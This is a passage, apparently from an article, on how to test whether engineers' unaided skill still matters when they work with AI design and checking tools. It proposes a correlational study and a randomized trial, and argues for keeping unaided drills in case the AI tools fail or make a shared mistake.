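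It can then check whether individual engineers with high unaided scores catch more of the faults that the AI checker misses. If they do, unaided skill seems to matter even for people who always have AI. If a large enough sample shows no relationship, the case for testing people with their tools becomes much stronger. A randomized trial would be better evidence, because good engineers may do well on both measures for other reasons. Half the engineers would practice regularly without AI for a year, and everyone would then take the same aided test.

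The answer may differ between jobs, since Chan and colleagues expect the gap between people and AI to depend on the task and on how expert the people are. No aided test can show how engineers would cope if the software failed or they had reason to distrust it, so an organization that might face either situation will need some unaided drills whatever the trial finds. If the AI that designs the platform and the AI that checks it both wrongly assume that the joints are clamped, the agency will need an engineer who knows that they rotate to catch the mistake.
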